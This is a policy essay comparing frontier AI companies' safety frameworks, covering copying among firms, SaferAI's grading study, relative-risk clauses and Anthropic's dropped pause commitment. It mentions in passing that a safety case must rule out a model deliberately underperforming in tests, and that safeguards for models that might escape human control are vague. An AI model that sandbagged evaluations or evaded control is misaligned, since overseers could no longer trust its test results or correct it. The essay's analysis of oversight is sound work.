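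The survey is more than three years old and describes opinion in the months after GPT-4's release. More recent consensus exercises have focused on testing. According to the AI Security Institute, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published areas of agreement and open questions about AI evaluations in February 2026, then met in Seoul in July to continue outlining best practice. In October the institute set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. Some practices that a good framework would rely on are apparently still unfinished.

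### What governments recognised

Before the first international AI safety summit in 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so. The government also published its own list of nine practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and described practice as still evolving. Its announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, said the list was not policy that anyone had to enact.

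The laws are stronger support. CSIS compared nine texts: six US state bills, some now law, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for transparency legislation. All nine require or promise that developers will have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Eight also include security measures, and CSIS was surprised that the exception was Anthropic's proposal.

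This agreement is between governments more than between governments and companies, because only Anthropic's proposal comes from a single company, and Anthropic wrote it as advice to legislators. For company practice, CSIS relied on a separate Oxford study, which found that several published frameworks matched the EU code well.

Like the companies, the governments agree on procedure but differ on substance. The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over a billion dollars in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. Its heaviest duties begin at a tenth of the computing power at which California's law starts to cover a model.

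CSIS's explanation for the agreement only partly supports the favourable view. CSIS found that the texts had "evolved together", with the same companies, academics and campaign groups contributing to several at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which the governor vetoed, and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. If those people were well informed, their influence may have improved every text, but a legislature that took their advice did not independently confirm it.

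CSIS also found that the measures that survived were those closest to industry practice. California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation of models from their bills, although 98 per cent of the experts in the 2023 survey had supported outside audits. Illinois kept the requirement. CSIS called the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubted that they would be enough, even with the force of law.

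### From approval to effect

People's approval of a practice is good evidence that it is sound when they have seen it succeed and fail. Aviation engineers, for example, can judge a safety rule using investigations of past crashes. AI specialists have no comparable record for the extreme harms that the frameworks address, and a few years without such harms would be almost no evidence that the practices work.

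Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 97.0 per cent without the safeguard and 98.5 per cent with it, so three such years would favour the claim that the safeguard works by odds of only about 1.015 to 1. Frameworks are too recent for anyone to confirm that even an excellent safeguard works from the absence of catastrophes, so experts have to rely on reasoning and on tests of the individual parts, such as hiring people to attack Alder's filters.

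Judging safety from those tests takes a further step, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues described in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post from the UK institute. A developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Engineers call this combination a safety case. For Alder, the claim might be that the released model gives a biology student no significant help with a weapon, and the evidence might be that hired attackers failed to get such help in a month. The argument would have to show that real attackers are no better than the hired ones, that a month was long enough, and that the model did not deliberately underperform in tests.

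In the same post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that frameworks had "become standard practice" among frontier developers and that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. Both statements can be true, because companies can publish frameworks without being able to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In this field, "best practice" often means the best that anyone currently does. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, called the measurement of AI safety relatively immature in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

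Expert reasoning still supports the narrower claim that a framework without testing or weight security has a serious gap. A developer that never tests its models cannot know which ones need stronger safeguards. If it leaves its weights unprotected, a single theft can defeat all its deployment mitigations. These arguments don't depend on a record of past catastrophes, and the firms, the surveyed experts and the legislators all had good reason to accept them. An assessor could fairly reject Alder's framework for lacking either testing or weight security, but finding both would not be enough to conclude that Alder is safe to release.

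## The case that firms copied one another

Twelve companies may have published frameworks without each thinking through the reasons for testing a model and guarding its weights, though those reasons would persuade most people who considered them. Several of the frameworks can be traced to earlier documents.

### The line of descent

METR wrote its 2023 proposal for others to adopt, with sample wording for each component of a policy, and hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong version within a few months. METR credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the content and design. Anthropic (2023) thanked METR, particularly for its help with tests of autonomous abilities, and hoped its policy would inspire policymakers, non-profits and other companies. By October 2024, Anthropic wanted its approach to governing risk to be "exportable".

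Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Version 3.1, 2026) has a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it. The footnote links to the UK government's 2023 list of practices, METR's page on safety commitments, Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages about their own frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. The company is a founding member of the Forum, so those reports partly reflect Google's own earlier views.

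G42 says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR", and its press release credits both with helping to shape its governance and risk mitigation. SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. METR therefore proposed the general scheme, advised both the first company to adopt it and one of the later ones, and then compared the resulting frameworks.

The case that Microsoft copied OpenAI rests on its risk levels, which are low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's first framework also rated models as medium, high or critical. The shared names are weak evidence, because security engineers grade software flaws with the same words, but the two medium levels also match in substance. METR noted that OpenAI rated two of its models medium because they could help experts plan attacks with known biological agents, and Microsoft's medium level also covers help to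 experts with known weapons. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted allowed the release only of models rated medium or below after safeguards, and Microsoft likewise tries to bring riskier models down to medium. OpenAI has since dropped the medium level and kept only high and critical, so Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, apparently still uses part of OpenAI's old design.

Two smaller borrowings involve vocabulary. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later framework has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Magic lists a danger called "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)", a name and abbreviation METR had used in 2023. Someone who worried independently about self-copying software would be unlikely to choose the same phrase.

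Six companies' frameworks also share two concerns about biological weapons. One is that AI could help less skilled people get an existing kind of weapon, and the other is that it could help more capable groups get a new one.

| Company | Help for less skilled people | Help towards something new |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | People with a basic technical background make and deploy a CBRN weapon | State programmes with expert teams advance greatly, for example through novel designs |
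| OpenAI | Novices create a known threat | Experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat |
| Microsoft | People with a science education develop a known threat | Experts with a doctorate develop a novel threat |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill obtain known medium-impact weapons | Highly skilled groups develop high-impact agents with novel capabilities |
| Magic | A non-expert makes a viable pandemic agent | An expert makes a novel biological threat |
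| G42 | Someone with introductory biology develops a weapon | The model helps to design novel, more damaging weapons |

Copying would explain the similarities between the frameworks, but so would a common source outside the industry. METR's 2023 proposal cited biologists who had argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that had hindered past weapons programmes. If the companies consulted the same few biosecurity specialists, they could have arrived at similar thresholds without reading one another's drafts. The agreement would then have a better basis than copying, but it would still rest on few independent opinions.

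Shared gaps are usually better evidence of copying than shared strengths, because two careful writers can easily get the same thing right. Of the gaps Ziosi and colleagues found, the missing link between test scores and real-world risk is weak evidence of copying, because nobody has a reliable method for making that link and each company could have left it out for its own reasons. The lack of a process for finding unlisted risks is stronger evidence, because the international standards describe such a process.

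The evidence of copying is weaker for xAI and Meta. xAI's numerical tests of how often a model refuses or lies resemble nothing in the earlier frameworks, and Meta starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. Both companies followed the outline they had accepted at Seoul, but they filled it in differently.

### Why organisations in a field grow alike

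The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in an established field often become alike without evidence that the common form works better. A field, in their sense, is everyone involved in an area of activity, including suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals. They called the process institutional isomorphism ("isomorphism" means sameness of form) and described three mechanisms: coercive, mimetic and normative.

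**Coercive** pressure comes from organisations that a firm depends on, above all the state. It may be a formal rule, as when a factory fits pollution controls to satisfy a regulator, or an informal expectation. Neither the British government's 2023 request for safety policies nor the Seoul commitments carried a penalty, but companies that wanted good relations with governments had reason to comply. The pressure has continued in the United States. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese business news article that relays unnamed sources, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

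**Mimetic** change is copying under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to model themselves on apparently successful ones when they understood their technology poorly or had unclear goals. One of their examples was nineteenth-century Japan, whose government modelled its army on France's and its navy on Britain's. AI developers face similar uncertainty and acknowledge it. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because of the "nascent and evolving understanding" of risk assessment, and Google says that its framework rests on early research.

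Given this uncertainty, some companies rely on one another's judgements about particular models as well as on the form of one another's documents. G42 presumes that its model is safe if it scores below another developer's safe model, and Google may count security as adequate if it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as a starting point for developers, goes further. It presumes that a model belongs in the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless later evidence suggests otherwise. The developers of those three models had decided only that the models might have reached the threshold, and had added safeguards as a precaution. A company that adopted METR's presumption would therefore be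 classifying its own model on the basis of other firms' precautionary decisions.

**Normative** pressure comes from professions, whose members tend to share an idea of what competent work looks like because they have similar training, meet in the same networks and move between the same employers. The profession behind the frameworks is small. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 李. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing and language of its proposal. Karnofsky later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic in 2025. People in this circle could reproduce a document's approach without copying it, because the same people helped to write or explain several of the documents.

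DiMaggio and Powell recognised that organisations find it easier to recruit staff, deal with other organisations and pass as legitimate when they look like their peers. They also suggested that early adopters of an innovation usually want to perform better, while later ones may adopt it mainly because it has become expected. If so, later frameworks should keep the headings of earlier ones but lose some of the content. NVIDIA's reference to pausing development "when necessary" fits this pattern, as does Cohere's security section, which describes ordinary business measures. Microsoft's and G42's frameworks fit less well, since both came later and contain all nine of METR's elements.

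### What keeps the firms aligned

Several channels help keep the frameworks similar as each company revises its own. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, where members work out common positions, and Google's footnote shows that a member's framework has drawn on the Forum's reports.

Outside evaluators are another channel through which practices can spread between firms. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic called METR's expertise "instrumental" in designing Anthropic's first evaluation procedures. Companies that share an evaluator have a reason to define their thresholds in terms that its tests can measure. They also benefit from its experience with their rivals, so some of the agreement among their frameworks may reflect learning.

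The leading companies now want a more formal arrangement. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with others on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gave the body's tentative name and said that it would be based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan had not independently verified the report, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

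The body's reported tasks include setting standards for testing models before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and certifying auditors. According to 李, it would also decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. 李 names Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, among the possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Companies would then have much less need to copy one another, because a single body would interpret their commitments for them, perhaps with advice from the people who first proposed such commitments.

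Some critics within the field worry that the plan will become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who may have little say in the standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve the underlying problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public concern. That motive is consistent with DiMaggio and Powell's account of why organisations become alike.

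Competition law limits how far rivals can coordinate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging". A published framework raises less of a problem, because any rival can read it and adopt its provisions without a meeting or an agreement.

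BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among ten companies that signed a "Paris call" with Canada and five other countries. Google and Meta had not signed. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

### From frameworks to law and back

METR expected company policies to help prepare for regulation, with developers trying out the tests, resolving practical difficulties and training people whom regulators could later hire. It did not want the law simply to copy the policies, and thought outsiders would probably demand more than companies had imposed on themselves.

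GovAI judges that the laws built on the companies' frameworks, which they clearly resemble. California's law requires developers to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The EU's code requires tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. Legislators could have started from something else, such as the probability of harm, which aviation regulators use, but they adopted the companies' existing approach.

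METR's 2025 example then gave companies a text they could copy. METR based it primarily on the EU code and secondarily on its own list of common elements, which it had compiled from the companies' frameworks. It released the example into the public domain as an editable document with placeholders. A company could fill in the blanks without acknowledging the source, so it is hard to tell how many have done so. METR warned that the example was not necessarily its ideal and that the sample safeguards might be insufficient.

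Companies that start from a template also adopt any changes made to it. What appears to be an earlier copy of METR's template required independent verification for high-stakes decisions, whereas in the August 2025 text, outside assessment "may inform" them. A company that started from the later text would inherit the weaker provision, perhaps without knowing that a stronger one had existed.

Google's 2026 framework uses some of the same legal vocabulary, including "model-independent information", "post-market monitoring" and the "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models. All three expressions also appear in METR's example, and their most likely common source is the EU code. Google's footnote listing its influences includes Anthropic's document on complying with California's law. So Anthropic helped establish the kind of framework that California's law built on, wrote a new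 document to comply with that law, and through it became a source for Google a second time.

A provision's value as evidence depends partly on its date. A company that made a commitment in 2023 or 2024 did so voluntarily, even if it was copying another company, but by 2026 the law may require the same commitment. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to track manipulation as a risk again, in a document written to meet legal requirements. METR's December 2025 comparison already mixes the two periods, because some companies had revised their frameworks after the EU code appeared and others had not.

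Copying will become harder to distinguish from legal compliance as more countries legislate. In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to require frontier developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks, according to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government had not yet published draft legislation or said which companies the rules would cover.

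### What copying can do well

The shared measures may be good even if firms copied them from one another. A nineteenth-century surgeon who washed his hands only to imitate a respected colleague still infected fewer patients. Most useful practices spread through people who never tested them, and a small company with no biosecurity staff might do worse by inventing its own thresholds than by adopting OpenAI's.

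Google gives a more specific defence, arguing that some safeguards do society much less good unless every developer of a similarly capable model adopts them. Suppose that Alder's developer filters out requests for help with weapons, while a rival sells an equally capable model without filters. An attacker will use the rival's model. In this case the safeguard works only if other developers copy it, so a regulator should want more copying. This is a good reason for companies to adopt the same safeguard, but it applies equally to weak and strong filters, so it cannot show that they have chosen the right one.

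There is also evidence that later adopters examined what they borrowed. METR's 2023 proposal gave biological weapons and self-replicating models as example dangers. Biological weapons now appear in some form in eleven of the twelve frameworks. Only Magic kept self-replication as a threshold under METR's name for it, while Anthropic, which had worked with METR from the start, reduced it to a checkpoint for further testing. Firms that copied mechanically would have kept both. G42, which had METR's help, added its own commitment to develop safeguards for specialised biological design tools, an area where it acknowledged there was less research.

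But a company can examine a proposal for its cost as well as its merit, and companies seldom give reasons for their choices in the frameworks. The first three frameworks all included a commitment to stop development, and the four companies that made no such commitment all published later. Amazon, one of the four, uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", a name that closely resembles that of Google DeepMind's levels. Google DeepMind also set conditions for halting development, but Amazon promised only to hold back release.

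## The case that the frameworks share only what every firm would accept

A company that borrows a rival's framework can leave out any provision it would rather not follow. If enough companies do this, the frameworks will share only provisions that no company objected to. Their agreement would then reflect what the least willing company would accept more than the size of the risks.

METR's counts can't test this idea, because a vague promise counts as much as a firm one. Testing it requires grading the wording, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did for all twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They did the study at SaferAI, the French non-profit that advised G42 on its framework.

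### Grading the wording

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each group makes up a quarter of the total score.

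One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons. A framework gets 0 per cent if it does not mention this and 10 if it barely acknowledges it. Fuller treatments get 25, 50, 75 or 90, and 100 is for the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two colleagues then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

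Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision in any framework.

| Group of criteria | Lowest company | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
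|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% | 22 points |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% | 36 points |

These figures come from the results in the 2026 revision of the study. Its abstract and executive summary put the peer ceiling at 51 per cent instead of 54. The difference comes entirely from the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation, which is 39 per cent in the results but 28 per cent, OpenAI's own score in that group, in the executive summary. The four ceilings average 54 with the 39 and 51 with the 28, so 54 is probably correct and 51 a leftover or a slip.

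The lowest scores are the study's closest approximation to what all the frameworks share. A framework that had the lowest score of any company in each group of criteria would score 6 per cent overall. A framework that matched the weakest provision on each of the 65 criteria would score 6 per cent or less.

Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so 18 per cent should not be read as a failing grade. They took their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have managed danger for decades, by way of *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. That earlier proposal also came largely from SaferAI, so the organisation is grading companies against its own idea of a good framework. A different assessor might give less weight to internal audit and more to testing. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the absolute scores, though it also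 depends on the criteria being worth meeting.

### Stronger provisions that few companies adopt

The peer ceiling helps answer the excuse that frameworks are weak because nobody could promise more. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, wanted to reach the ceiling. It could copy G42's yearly external audits and formal risk committee of senior managers, and Naver's rule that the board, or the board's risk committee, makes the final decision. For security, it could follow Amazon's framework, which spends nearly three pages on the subject and specifies the encryption standards Amazon uses. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously and ruled out contracts that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. All of these commitments were in published documents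 when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, but no company had made all of them.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20. Only G42 has a dedicated management committee on risk, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that weak governance may be a failure to adopt known practices. Risk analysis may be a different problem, because the ceiling there is only 39 per cent. No company states the probability of severe harm it would accept, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate such a probability.

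There are reasons to discount the ceiling a little. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company far from the dangerous thresholds can promise a lot because it doesn't expect to have to deliver soon. The highest of twelve scores is also the most likely to reflect a generous reading. And SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall and holds several of the top scores in governance.

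The study also grades documents, so a careful company with a thin framework scores worse than a careless one with a thorough framework. It checks whether a framework includes a process but not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything. These limits matter less when asking what the companies agree on, since that agreement is also between documents.

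### Agreement on who decides

If companies kept only what everyone could accept, they should agree most on the least burdensome commitments. The scores fit this fairly well. One of the strongest results in the study is for a protocol that sets out who decides whether to go ahead with a model and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies score 50 per cent or more on it.

The frameworks agree less on what those people must then decide. No company scores above 50 per cent on committing to halt development if safeguards prove insufficient, and eight score 25 or less. xAI scores 50 for saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks "material and unjustifiable". Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common in these passages. As at OpenAI, executives made the final decision under Anthropic's 2025 policy, in this case the chief executive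 and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Alder's developer could comply fully with a framework like this and still release the model.

No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none sets a measurable standard for its deployment mitigations, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that must fail. Either commitment could embarrass a company or delay a product.

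Cost doesn't explain every gap, however. Nine companies score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three score 10 per cent at most. Stelling and colleagues note that such a search could be as simple as a literature review. OpenAI's first framework had a workstream for it, which has since gone. It is hard to see a commercial reason for twelve companies to avoid something so cheap, and copying or inattention explains this gap better.

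Amazon's detailed security section fits this case, even though good security is expensive, because it describes what Amazon already did. Amazon sells security, and one of the measures in its framework is its own cloud encryption service. The most detailed commitments often describe existing practice.

### Safeguards to be specified later

The frameworks are also more precise about models that companies already have than about the more dangerous ones they expect to build. Anthropic's 2025 policy described its Level 2 security measures under six headings, gave only general aims for Level 3 and set no standard for Level 4. OpenAI detailed the security it requires at its High level but not at Critical. G42 specified deployment mitigations for three of its four levels but not the fourth.

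Other provisions commit a company to work out its safeguards later. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind lists measures its mitigations "may include". The vaguest provisions concern models that might escape human control, where the median score for safeguards is 6 per cent. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that such a model was safe but did not explain how it would do so, and Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches".

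Companies have a respectable reason not to specify safeguards in advance. Nobody knows which ones will work against abilities that no model yet has, and a company that committed to safeguards in 2024 might now be stuck with bad ones. But without that commitment, outsiders can't tell whether the company is ready until the dangerous model exists. OpenAI reached that point in September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical before it had finished rewriting the framework.

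Deferral also makes agreement easier to reach. Twelve companies can all say they will find suitable protections for a very dangerous model, even if they might not agree on which ones.

### Measuring risk against competitors

Several frameworks contain a relative-risk clause, a provision that lets the company weigh or lower its safeguards by reference to what competitors' models already make possible. Stelling and colleagues found these clauses in different places:

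- **Meta** has one in its threshold, since a model must "uniquely enable" an attack to reach the Critical level.
- **Anthropic's** 2025 policy had one in its safeguards. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.
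- **OpenAI** also allows itself to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient in the light of competitors' practices.
- **Google DeepMind** has one that applies to release. Since version 3.0 it can justify deployment on the ground that a model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models pose.

Google DeepMind's version can cancel the effect of its own biological threshold. That threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so Alder could easily cross it and still go on sale because a rival's model was just as dangerous.

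Such a clause makes sense for one company at one moment, but several companies using it can end up worse off together. Suppose Alder's developer and two rivals sell equally capable models, each with filters that stop 99 of every 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A fourth company then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 90. Attackers who can choose will use the fourth model, so 10 of every 100 of their attempts succeed, whatever the other three companies do.

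Alder's developer consults its clause. Strict filters annoy legitimate biologists, and loosening them to the fourth company's level would add almost no risk, since attackers have already gone elsewhere. So it loosens them, and the two rivals do the same for the same reason. Then the fourth company improves its filters so that they stop 99 attempts in 100. If the others had kept their strict filters, this would have cut the attackers' success rate from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100. Instead, the attackers move to Alder and still succeed 10 times in 100. Each company's arithmetic was correct, but none accounted for the chance that the weakest company would improve.

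Small increases can also add up. If a clause let each new release add a tenth to the risk that existing models already pose, the permitted risk would more than double after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Every company could truthfully call its own increase modest, while the public would bear the total. The actual clauses contain no such figure, but they do rest on words like "small" and "marginal".

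The Frontier Model Forum defended flexibility on this point in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, it argued that static thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The example above partly supports this argument. Until the fourth company repairs its filters, the three careful ones lose customers and prevent almost nothing. If they lose enough customers, the least careful company might come to lead the field.

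The strength of the defence depends on how attackers behave and whether rivals ever improve. Strict filters still stop an attacker who uses only the chatbot he already pays for. If a regulator is likely to force the fourth company to fix its filters within the year, keeping strict filters in the meantime is worthwhile. If the rival has published its weights for anyone to download, no repair is possible and the case for the clause is much stronger. A careful clause could draw these distinctions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may need a way to coordinate.

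The clauses also weaken any inference from the companies' agreement. If several companies set their safeguards partly by looking at one another, those safeguards will tend to match whether or not they are adequate.

### How the texts changed

Commitments that companies accept only while they are easy to keep should weaken when they become harder to keep. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which allowed a comparison of the old and new wording.

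| Company and versions | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers would try to break the safeguards | xAI may give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat | It may notify them if it decides this is warranted |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The company will update its safety case through red-teaming and new threat models | It may update the safety case if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
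| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The threshold for AI research is a substantial speed-up, such as double the 2020–2024 pace | The speed-up is relative to "historical rates", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Two cyberattack thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

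Google DeepMind's relative-risk clause on deployment was also new in version 3.0. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its February draft and removed them in August. Stelling and colleagues, citing a tracker called AI Lab Watch, report that xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds in July. The removal is consistent with xAI deciding that the thresholds were badly chosen, and also with it wanting to avoid the consequences of crossing them.

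A company may revise its framework because it has learned something. A first attempt at a threshold is likely to be wrong somewhere, and a company that could never change its text would be foolish to write anything precise. A company might also simplify its public document while it tightens its internal practice. Stelling and colleagues complain that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell which happened, and they don't claim to know themselves.

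If companies were changing their frameworks only because they were learning, we would roughly expect them to loosen some early commitments and tighten others. Google DeepMind did widen its coverage, adding manipulation and misalignment. But recent changes to commitments to stop have all weakened them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The index also notes that OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to what competitors do.

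Those four companies also lengthened their frameworks over the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The frameworks now contain more text on which risks to assess and less commitment to stopping, which is roughly what one would expect if they keep what every firm can accept.

### Anthropic's dropped pause

Anthropic's change was the most prominent, and the company explained it at the greatest length. Its 2025 policy still began with a public commitment, which Anthropic dated to 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed the requirement that Anthropic pause even if its competitors did not.

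Anthropic said the new version came from more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and promised more transparency about its decisions. The main reason for the change was competition. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The careful developer would lose its place at the frontier, and with it some influence over how the technology develops.

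By contrast, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic on the day of the release, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though the writer expected people to be upset. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. It had just been easy to get the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably.

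People got that impression, and not only through carelessness. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The word "implicitly" leaves some room for interpretation, but the sentence has no exception for competitors. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* made a similar point about the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. The paper had said developers would delay if necessary, and the commenter thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

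Both sides are partly right. The escape clause was in the text, and METR had suggested something like it in 2023, though only as an exception for emergencies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, competitors' conduct could also excuse the company from a general rule. Now a duty to delay arises only in two narrow situations. The ordinary situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless, no longer triggers a pause.

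Anthropic added in version 3.1 of its framework that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company can do this without a framework.

Stelling and colleagues treat the episode as a model of how to revise openly, because Anthropic published its reasons. They scored the framework as it stood before the change, so Anthropic's 34 per cent includes credit for the old commitment but none for the outside reviews it has since promised.

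### Two documents at one company

In December 2025, about two months before it dropped the pause, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

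Comparing the two documents is a useful test of what a company will bind itself to, because only one is designed to carry a penalty. The legal document now has better coverage. It includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the current voluntary thresholds omit, as well as sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The law evidently led Anthropic to address some risks it had chosen to leave out of its own thresholds.

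The voluntary policy looked stronger at the time. Stelling and colleagues scored it instead of the compliance framework because they found it more comprehensive. In announcing the compliance framework, Anthropic described tiers of capability, mitigations, protection of model weights and responses to incidents, but did not mention a promise to stop. The best-known promise to stop was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could rewrite at will and soon rewrote.

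It would be unfair to suggest that Anthropic arranged this in advance, since it made the promise two years before the California law existed, and a company's lawyers have good reason to keep a statement of ideals separate from a document that can lead to fines. But other companies face the same incentive. When a company can be penalized for breaking its promises, the safest promises are those it is already sure of keeping. OpenAI's legal document, too, lists more kinds of risk than its voluntary one.

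### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, covering evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel's grades for the five companies that have frameworks resemble SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 frameworks | Future of Life Institute grade, 2026 |
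|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
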